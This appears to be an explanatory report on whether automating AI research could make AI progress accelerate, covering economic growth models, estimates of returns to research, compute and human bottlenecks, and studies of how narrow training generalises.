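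People still do the work that no automatic score covers. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recommends systems like AlphaEvolve for problems that can be reduced to optimising one number or a set of numbers. Its researchers still had to design the environment, find out why results were worse on new data, and fix a series of computing bottlenecks. Their project was safety research, so a tool that speeds up AI development can speed up some safety work too.

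### Money, people and data

A narrow system's success can attract money even if nobody reuses its method. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then best known for a program that had learned to play Atari games. According to Fortune (2026), the purchase scared Elon Musk so much that he decided to start a rival with Sam Altman. That rival, OpenAI, later built ChatGPT. The Atari program therefore played some part in starting the race for chips. It was not the only cause, since DeepMind openly aimed at general AI and Google was buying its researchers as well as its results.

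Cunningham and colleagues describe a more ordinary version of this process. More capable AI brings a company revenue, and the company spends it on chips and data that make its AI more capable still. They consider it self-evident that this already happens, although outside investors still provide much of the money. A profitable narrow product could contribute in the same way if its owner spent the proceeds on general AI.

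Researchers also take skills from one project to the next. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, says that Ioannis Antonoglou joined DeepMind and wrote a clean version of the Atari program's code for other researchers to use. A year later David Silver began work on AlphaGo, which built on that program, and Antonoglou worked on AlphaGo too. IT Brew (2025) reported that Silver was DeepMind's vice-president of reinforcement learning by August 2025. People with careers like these bring experience from games into a company's main research, but we can't tell from their careers how much later that research would have happened with other people.

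The training run by Mehta and colleagues is a clearer case for data. Experts wrote 1,700 programming tasks with hidden checks. The reward was the share of requested checks that the model passed, but it fell to zero if the model broke something that had worked before. After training, Kimi K2.7 Code, an openly available model, did better on all six programming benchmarks the researchers tried. Its score on one test of adding features to existing software rose from 31 to 43 per cent. On another, made up of projects that can take many hours, it completed five of the 20 tasks instead of one. Surge AI, the company behind the study, sells training data and so has an interest in the result. But the improvement held on three of the benchmarks, taken together, that came out after the company had collected the tasks and were not just revisions of one another.

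### Many services and no general agent

Narrow tools might eventually do all of AI research together. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) divided the field into tasks such as developing training algorithms, creating benchmarks, searching for better model designs and designing chips. He argued that none of these tasks needs an AI that can do everything. One tool could design a system and another could test it, without any AI rewriting itself. These tools might build a general agent, but they would not need one to do the research.

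Drexler reasoned that AI will gradually automate human tasks, and so will automate the parts of AI research that still require people. The argument is valid, but it assumes that AI can automate every human task, which many sceptics would dispute. Drexler expected that people would be needed for a long time to create fundamentally new designs and to decide where to direct automated searches.

On this view, there is no single moment when AI becomes able to improve itself. Drexler thought the feedback was already under way in 2019, because AI systems were finding better network designs and training methods. Each new service speeds up research a little. He therefore suggested using the automation of AI research as an early indicator of faster progress, which should give safety researchers more warning than a hidden threshold would. But he saw "no obvious limits" to the eventual pace.

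The services model also changes what counts as general AI. In his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler wrote that "Automated service development is general intelligence". A collection of services that can build any new service on request would be general even if every service in it were narrow. A narrow service can still have broad knowledge. Drexler's example is a translation service with knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology that only translates.

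Companies have since mostly used general language models that can write code, run experiments and interpret the results, instead of a separate specialised system for each task. AlphaEvolve combines the two approaches by giving general models a narrow task. Drexler was right that AI could speed up its own development before any system could do all of it, but the systems companies use are much less specialised than his examples from 2019.

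### When only the checkable work speeds up

AI might automate the parts of research that a computer can score and leave the rest to people. Cunningham and colleagues model this by dividing AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. The division is between skills rather than systems, so one language model can have excellent narrow capabilities and mediocre broad ones.

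Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms depends only on narrow capabilities. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. This affects the speed of further discoveries directly, because earlier ideas can make later ones easier or harder to find, and indirectly, because better algorithms make AI better at research. If the two effects together speed up discovery by more than 1 per cent, algorithmic progress keeps accelerating. Their rough calibration suggests that the combined effect is not yet that large.

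For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, better algorithms must keep improving them. Suppose the two effects add up to 1.2 per cent, but each 1 per cent gain in efficiency weakens the benefit to broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent. The sum for broad capabilities is then 0.9 per cent, below the 1 per cent needed for acceleration. AI would get better at optimising algorithms at an accelerating rate, while its judgement or its ability to run a business would improve without accelerating. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, while judging a new model design may take an expensive training run. Such lopsided acceleration could still be dangerous, because success at some harmful tasks, such as breaking into computer systems, is also easy to check.

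Even progress on narrow systems can be fast at first and then stall. Suppose training a model costs 100 units and AI can reduce only half of that. If AI halves this part in every round, the total falls to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25, but never reaches 50. The first round cuts the total by 25 per cent, the third by 10 per cent and the sixth by only about 1.5 per cent. After that, nearly all further savings have to come from the half that AI can't reduce. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast.

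A stall could be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI optimising benchmarks might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples while in use, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. In a note for METR about the paper, two of its authors list research-specific skills among several reasons an acceleration might fade, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

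### Whether training on maths and code carries over

Experiments with language models offer a partial test of how separate these abilities are. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 models that were good at maths and found that most had failed to carry their gains over to other areas. The training method seemed to matter most, so the researchers trained one model on maths alone in different ways. With reinforcement learning, its score on a programming test rose from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent, and its score for following instructions stayed at about 70 per cent. When it instead learned to imitate a larger model's detailed solutions, its programming score fell to 21.9 per cent and its instruction-following score fell to 42.3 per cent.

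Later work found that reinforcement learning is less dependable than this. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same maths problems. On many other tasks, one model improved while the other got worse. Adding programming problems helped with programming but not with everything else.

Cheng and colleagues also compared how one of the models solved problems before and after training. After training, it used an average of 2.66 distinct approaches per question, down from 3.24. Only about one in eight of its answers used an approach that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. Training on maths therefore seems mainly to change which approaches a model tends to use. This helps with other tasks that need the same approaches but can hurt performance on tasks that need different ones.

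Whether training in one subject helps in others also depends on the subject. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training on maths improved performance in every other area tested, but training on database queries worsened performance in maths.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between questions with checkable answers and open-ended conversation. After training on maths, a small model's score on a programming test rose from 58.5 to 82.9 per cent, even though the training included almost no programming. Its score on a conversation test rose from 4.3 to 29.9 per cent, compared with 61.2 per cent after training on conversation. The model trained on conversation did almost as well on a standard maths test as the one trained on maths. Most of the gains on checkable tasks appeared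 with only 1,000 training questions, which suggests that training largely brought out abilities the model already had.

These results partly support the division that Cunningham and colleagues draw. Training on checkable problems often helps with other checkable problems, and it helps somewhat, but less, with messier ones. However, all these experiments started with a model already trained on a vast amount of text. They show how narrow training affects a general system, and provide little evidence about a system trained only on Go positions or proteins.

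### Which narrow projects move the date

Projects most clearly bring general systems nearer when they improve a step in AI research itself. Examples include faster training code, better chip designs and training that makes general models better programmers, since companies use the same models to write research software. One such project may save only a few days, as AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time did, but companies can run many. A new method of learning could save far more, as the transformer probably did, but it is hard to recognise in advance.

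A system built for one scientific task hardly brings self-improving AI closer. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, and more than 3 million researchers use the results, but knowing a protein's shape does not help anyone train a language model. Hassabis calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" and expects future general systems to use AlphaFold as a tool. AlphaFold's success may have drawn some money and talent into AI, so it probably had some effect on the timing. But stopping work of this kind would set medicine back a great deal and give safety researchers very little extra time.

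The same kind of project can also matter less as the field matures. In 2016, a champion Go program was strong evidence for methods that few people had seen work on such a hard problem. A slightly better Go program today would mostly use methods that AI researchers already know.

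## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

Yudkowsky's multiplication factor, Bostrom's recalcitrance and Lambert's friction all describe the same balance. Better AI adds to the research effort, but researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Economists studied this balance in other industries long before anyone applied it to AI. Their standard model gives an exact condition for progress to keep accelerating, but the data needed to apply it to AI are poor.

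### The growth model

The model relies on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. If using 1 per cent more fertiliser raises a farm's wheat harvest by 0.3 per cent, the elasticity of the harvest with respect to fertiliser is 0.3.

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed that the flow of new ideas depends on research effort and on the ideas people already have. For AI, algorithmic efficiency (A) can stand for the stock of ideas. With research effort written as E, the equation is

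growth rate of A = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is the elasticity of growth with respect to effort, and is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth that a given effort produces by about 30 per cent.

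Efficiency grows at a steady rate only if effort rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. When growth is steady, λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio λ ÷ β, called the returns to research, therefore equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort grows by 10 per cent a year and efficiency by 5 per cent, the returns are 0.5.

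Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Replacing E with A, and letting θ absorb the number of chips, gives

growth rate of A = θ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is less than β, growth gradually fades as efficiency rises. If they are equal, efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. If λ is greater than β, which means returns are above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate and the acceleration sustains itself. Ideas can get harder to find in all three cases.

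In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it takes 18, those doublings last three months and four and a half months. If they take only three papers and four and a half papers, they last about six weeks and five weeks. If this second pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, so progress would have to hit some limit before then.

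Progress that later slows can still be fast at first. Suppose automation has cut the first doubling to one month. With returns of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, and five doublings take about ten months. With returns of 3, each doubling takes 37 per cent less time than the one before, and five take about two and a half months. Safety researchers would have about four times as long in the slower case. But even then, AI would improve roughly thirtyfold in under a year, which Forethought likens to the present growth of leading AI from software, chips and spending combined. This improvement would also come when AI could already do all of AI research.

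The model also assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible because research splits into only so many useful parallel tasks. It still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. Ord objects to the standard equation itself.

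### Returns in other industries and in software

The best-known measurements come from a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed their data for the whole US economy. Between 1948 and 2014, the output from a given amount of labour and capital grew by 1.41 per cent a year, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of about 0.27, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues reported. With returns that low, a self-improvement loop in AI software would fade quickly.

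These figures are less certain than they look because effort and productivity both rose steadily, which makes it hard to tell whether one caused the other. Erdil and colleagues calculated that 67 years of data gave only about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. They could not rule out that research effort, measured this way, had no effect on productivity.

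Chips show that returns can be high even when ideas get much harder to find. The eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cited against Bostrom is only about four doublings. If chip capacity doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, it doubled about 21 times, or about 5 times for each doubling of effort. Forethought puts this return at 5 to 7 for computing hardware, but warns that this may be too high. In this model, the history of chips is therefore evidence for acceleration.

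Erdil and colleagues' best software data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day, and converted gains in playing strength into savings in computing power. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which makes the returns about 0.83. If effort had risen in line with efficiency, each doubling of efficiency would have lowered the growth rate by only about 6 per cent.

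In four other fields they had only an average rate of improvement, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers.

| Field | Period | Returns, central estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (trials needed) | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
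| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Only the range for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. The rate of progress behind that estimate is based on a remark that better software had helped at least as much as better hardware, and on the usual two-year doubling for hardware. The other ranges allow for either fading or accelerating progress, and all the ranges assume the model is right.

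Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort can overstate the returns. For the chess engine Stockfish, this gives 2.4, almost three times the better estimate. The division is exact only when growth is steady, and a field that is still collecting easy gains can improve faster than its effort would sustain for long.

Eth and Davidson used these results and added a rough figure for algorithms in general. The efficiency of algorithms had improved by 28 per cent a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent, so the returns were about 4. They then raised their estimates because efficiency figures miss most new abilities and many techniques applied after a model's main training. Correcting for each omission might raise the estimate by up to a factor of two. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4 for AI, which they cut to between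 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, and AI researchers on a fixed number of chips would not. These adjustments are informed guesses, and they change the answer as much as the measurements do.

Returns must eventually fall to zero as software approaches physical limits. Eth and Davidson infer that the sooner AI can do all of AI research, the more likely the returns are still above 1 at that point. If so, reaching that point sooner would also make the change after it faster, contrary to Altman's hope. But this holds only if more of the possible improvements remain to be found when AI gets there, for example because companies bought more chips. If researchers just find the same improvements in less time, the returns at that point will be the same.

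### How fast AI methods improve

Any estimate for AI needs a rate of algorithmic progress, and the published rates vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several. A study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. The computing power needed to run a model that reaches a given score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates as high as tenfold a year for model development as a whole.

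At the other extreme, one group retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, so gains that did not depend on scale came to only about 9 per cent a year.

Much of the past progress may have needed growing computing power, and in that case better methods might add far less on a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may instead have found methods that suit large training runs because companies were making their runs larger every year. People or AI systems with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for different methods, and might find them.

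### Splitting the loop in two

The standard model adds all research effort together, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it means that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

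In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, which means the returns to each must exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less computing power, but projects still have to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets less computing power.

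Tadepalli combined four published rates of efficiency gain into an estimate of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure (0.92) by that of the second (0.86) gives returns of 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli started from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributed a little under half of that growth to better software. Tadepalli then used the time people took on 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. On this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about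 60 per cent of the work left to people. The returns for capability come to 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then ran simulations with values drawn from the range for each input. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the simulations, and efficiency had the lower returns in 80 per cent. The ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence, so the 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The rate of efficiency progress affected the results most. Progress kept accelerating in 85 per cent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

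The capability estimate is the weaker one. If people now did half of the research and the time horizon kept doubling every 131 days, their share would fall to about 3 per cent in 13 months. This projection depends on the 15 tasks in the sample that took people more than four hours. With all tasks longer than one hour included, each doubling automates only about 30 per cent of the remaining work. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. It also assumes that some human work always remains, so it describes the approach to full automation better than what happens afterwards.

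### The 15 per cent threshold

While people still do part of the research, effort does not rise in proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three elasticities:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

Progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1. They estimate the returns at about 1, because efficiency, staff and computing power for experiments each roughly tripled every year. To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they compared models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the computing power used to train them. Increasing that power by 1 per cent adds about 0.065 points, which is an elasticity of 6.5 on their scale. They assume a 1 per cent gain in efficiency has the same effect.

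With returns of 1, that gain in efficiency has to lead to at least 1 per cent more research effort. If 0.065 points must add 1 per cent, a whole point must add about 15 per cent. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15 per cent.

Nobody has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the work a researcher gets done in a given time. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any uplift in engineering. By the time of Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher, Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift. That is a compound increase of about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think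 even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

Uplift would have had to be about elevenfold to meet the threshold over those 16 points. At 15 per cent per point, compounded continuously, 16 points multiply efficiency by e^(16 × 0.15), or about 11, and with returns of 1, research effort has to grow as much as efficiency does.

This result depends heavily on the returns. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the returns are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, which a fourfold uplift would meet. If dividing growth rates overstates the returns as much as it did for chess, the threshold is about 45 per cent. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 uses the same method and similar data, so it is not independent support for returns near 1.

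A later, higher self-report cannot simply replace the fourfold figure, because people usually report how much faster they do their own work, and research also needs experiments, which do not speed up as much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If human work contributes to research effort in that proportion, making it four times as productive raises the total only about 1.6-fold, the cube root of four. That is about 3 per cent a point, and the loop would have to be roughly five times stronger to sustain itself. Naam estimated 5 to 10 times. Even a reported elevenfold uplift would therefore not show that a company had reached the threshold.

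The point gains being compared also have to match. If the newer model scores 20 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 16, research effort has to rise about twentyfold. Both estimates should also come from similar people answering the same question, but surveys differ in their respondents and their definitions of output.

### Why the answer could change within a year

An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points multiplied research effort by 1.3 and the next eight by 3.1, or about fourfold in total. The average is 9 per cent a point, but the last eight points added about 14 per cent each, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has probably been increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The leading models gained all 16 points in less than two years.

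The response also depends on how much of the research AI does. In one version of the model, the response is the percentage increase in AI researchers that one ECI point is worth, multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Older studies put that increase at 15 to 30 per cent. A company would reach the threshold by spending about half its research budget on running AI if the figure is 30 per cent, or nearly all of it if the figure is 15 per cent.

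OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share could have risen from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent, or from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent. If it has reached 10 per cent, it can grow at most tenfold more. The extra AI work also counts as research effort, so if efficiency gains don't speed up in proportion, the returns to research will turn out to be lower than 1.

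The calculation also leaves out efficiency gains, which are half of Tadepalli's model. Better methods let a company run more copies of an AI, and those extra copies could push progress past the threshold when capability gains alone fall short.

### Loops through chips and the wider economy

The argument so far assumes a fixed number of chips. If AI also improves chips, or earns money that pays for more of them, progress in software and chips can accelerate even if neither would accelerate alone. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up discovery by 0.7 per cent in software and 0.4 per cent in chip design, and a 1 per cent improvement in chips speeds it up by 0.7 per cent in chip design and 0.4 per cent in software. Neither field can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1 per cent, discovery in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, so progress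 in both accelerates.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition under which growth accelerates across any number of connected fields. The technological loops between fields and the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research, must together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. Infinite growth cannot happen in reality, but the result shows that, in the model, explosive growth requires little automation outside software.

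Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates, by judgement rather than from a model, the rough odds that each loop could sustain an acceleration on its own. It gives about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The two chip loops are more likely to sustain an acceleration but slower, since new chips and factories take years. If the acceleration depended on them, more time for safety work would remain after the threshold than if software alone were enough.

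### What the companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list three main unknowns that AI companies could help resolve: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside them, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments, data and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Efficiency growth is probably the most urgent, because the returns to research depend on it in every version of the model. Outsiders now have to estimate it with little reliable information about the computing power used to train AI models since 2024.

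Companies already have some of the other data. Tadepalli reports that Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI has automated it. Anthropic published only the totals. If it repeated the ratings every few months and published them for each kind of task, researchers could directly measure how fast the human share of research is shrinking, instead of inferring it from METR's 96 tasks as Tadepalli had to.

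A randomised trial would test the 15 per cent threshold more directly. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same computing power for experiments, and compare how much each group improves algorithmic efficiency. A 15 per cent difference between models one point apart would be hard to detect. If the models were five points apart, the teams with the newer one would have to do about twice as much research to meet the threshold, a difference that would be much easier to detect.

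## What could hold the loop back

High returns to research can speed up progress only if additional AI researchers can get everything else they need. They may have to wait for chips to test their ideas, for people to approve their plans or for a long training run to finish. Such limits could prevent an acceleration or merely cap it.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test most ideas about AI by training models, which takes chips. Suppose a company gets ten times as many researchers but no more chips. If thinking and experiments are substitutes, the extra researchers can make up for the shortage by planning better experiments, running smaller ones and dropping weak ideas early. If they are complements, most of the new researchers will have to wait for chips.

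Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. If researchers and chips start with equal weight in the standard formula, ten times as many researchers with the same chips raise research effort 4.3-fold when σ is 2, but only 1.8-fold when it is 0.5. Adding more researchers can raise effort without limit when σ is 2, but can at most double it when σ is 0.5.

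In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from how AI companies reacted as computing power became cheaper relative to staff. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means that when the relative price of computing power halves, a company gives each employee about six times as much of it. If σ is that high, a shortage of chips would not prevent an acceleration.

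Their second version counts experiments close to the size of the leading models instead of raw computing power. Chips became cheaper, but the leading models grew so quickly that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. The resulting estimate was −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments. Software alone could then sustain an acceleration only if ideas became easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

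Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently, which moved it just past the threshold between substitutes and complements.

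Companies spend a lot on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs of released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Most of the rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, other research and unreleased models. Final runs took 12 per cent of this spending at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies with far smaller budgets. But companies would buy many experiments whether these were essential or just better value than more staff, so these figures don't establish the value of σ.

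Even if researchers and experiments are complements, the limit on how much software progress can speed up could be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress about 30 times as fast. With equal weights on researchers and experiments, the same formula gives a speed-up of nearly three times for ten times as many researchers, and about 24 times for a million times as many.

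In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson called the need for large experiments the strongest objection to very fast software progress, but not a decisive one. Some improvements need little computing power, such as better prompts or tools for an existing model. Long training runs could also slow progress, but a company could shorten them by giving up some of its efficiency gains. If its AI made training 10,000 times as efficient, the company could train for one month instead of three and still gain a factor of about 3,300.

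How far thinking can replace testing depends on the problem. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, compares innovation to exploring a landscape. If the heights are random, even a brilliant explorer has to visit each point to learn its height, but if the heights follow a pattern, the explorer can infer many of them from a few measurements. AI research clearly has some pattern, since companies already use small experiments to plan large training runs, but nobody knows how much more a better researcher could learn from such experiments.

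Ho and Whitfill argue in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025) that the existing data are too weak to settle the matter. Counts of papers, for example, miss ideas from other fields. They recommend experiments as the best source of new evidence. A company could give some teams more AI researchers, others more chips, others both, and others neither. If the extra AI researchers helped only the teams that also got extra chips, the two would be strong complements.

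### Methods that pay off only at scale

A shortage of chips could also make new methods less useful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to estimate that efficiency rose almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, a figure they later lowered to 3,360-fold. Two changes account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The larger was the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, and the other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

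The advantage of transformers grew with scale. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 352. Much of the measured progress in methods may therefore have come from using transformers, which were invented in 2017, with more and more chips.

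If the supply of chips stopped growing, that source of progress would stop too. New methods that pay off only at scale would also be harder to find, because they can look unimpressive in small experiments. This weakens the hope that AI researchers could get by with small experiments, though some results do carry over to large models. For example, contestants in a race to train a tiny language model developed a training method called Muon, which companies have since used in models with up to a trillion parameters.

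The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had about 29 million parameters, so their figure for 2023 depends on a long extrapolation. Their study also doesn't cover models that reason at length before answering, which arrived later. By one estimate they cite, that change alone was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. So it is too early to conclude that progress on a fixed number of chips would be slow.

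The supply of chips is also still growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing power is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Leading developers can sustain this growth for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, Epoch AI expects that total chip production would have to grow faster, but investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

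Computing power grows slowly compared with software efficiency in an intelligence explosion. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software efficiency doubles nine times in 17 months, a 512-fold gain. Even if computing power quadrupled every year, it would rise only about sevenfold in that time. If better methods need computing power to grow as fast as software efficiency, progress would fall behind that calculation well before the ninth doubling.

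### People and data

People could hold the loop back in much the same way as chips could. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if AI can do only some parts of research, adding more AI without adding people helps less and less. If AI runs an experiment in one day and people then take two days to decide what to do next, an AI ten times as fast cuts the total only from 3 days to 2.1.

This limit lasts only as long as people keep their part of the work. AI may learn to judge results well enough to replace them, or a company may stop waiting for their approval. Davidson hopes that companies will keep people in charge of decisions about safety, ethics and law, and calls such caution "a very sensible bottleneck". A company can impose this limit on itself, unlike a shortage of chips, but can also drop it when a competitor gets close.

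Data may limit what AI can learn. Ord notes that training data leave out much of what people know but never put into words, so even a very intelligent AI could lack certain skills. This is less of a problem for AI research than for most work, because a computer can measure the results of training a model, and companies already use AI to generate training data. Better data can also improve AI. Gundlach and colleagues report that most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, while the creators of a newer collection claim a tenfold gain. A shortage of data would therefore probably leave gaps in AI's other abilities before it stopped AI from improving at AI research.

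### When the easy gains run out

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches. A person is slower but can reach the whole tree. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

share of apples left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples.

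Suppose agents can find 60 per cent of the possible improvements to a program and, for each $1,000 spent, they find half of those they can still find. They find 30 per cent of all improvements with the first $1,000, 15 per cent with the second and 7.5 per cent with the third. People find only a tenth of all remaining improvements for each $1,000, but they overtake the agents by $9,000 because the agents can never pass 60 per cent. A company would therefore do best to start with agents and switch to people when the next improvement would cost less to find with people.

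In this model, a new generation of agents causes a jump in progress, after which improvement returns to the human pace. The loop sustains itself only if easy improvements are dense enough. Each doubling of METR's time horizon has to produce improvements that more than double the next generation's horizon. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to be hard to see because companies release AI models so often and people keep making discoveries that give agents new things to improve. This makes it difficult to test this model of the loop against overall progress.

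A contest called the NanoGPT speedrun allows a more direct test. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Muon optimizer came from this contest and cut training time by 21 per cent when it was introduced. Two contributions made with the help of AI each cut training time by only about 1 per cent.

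METR (2026) compared what people and agents achieved for the same money. It used interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates to put the human labour needed for a 1 per cent improvement at about 16 hours, or $2,500. This cost stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the standard growth model, β would be close to zero over that range, meaning that ideas did not get harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Early in the contest, when people mostly imported known techniques, a 1 per cent improvement cost only about $200. The estimates of people's time are also rough.

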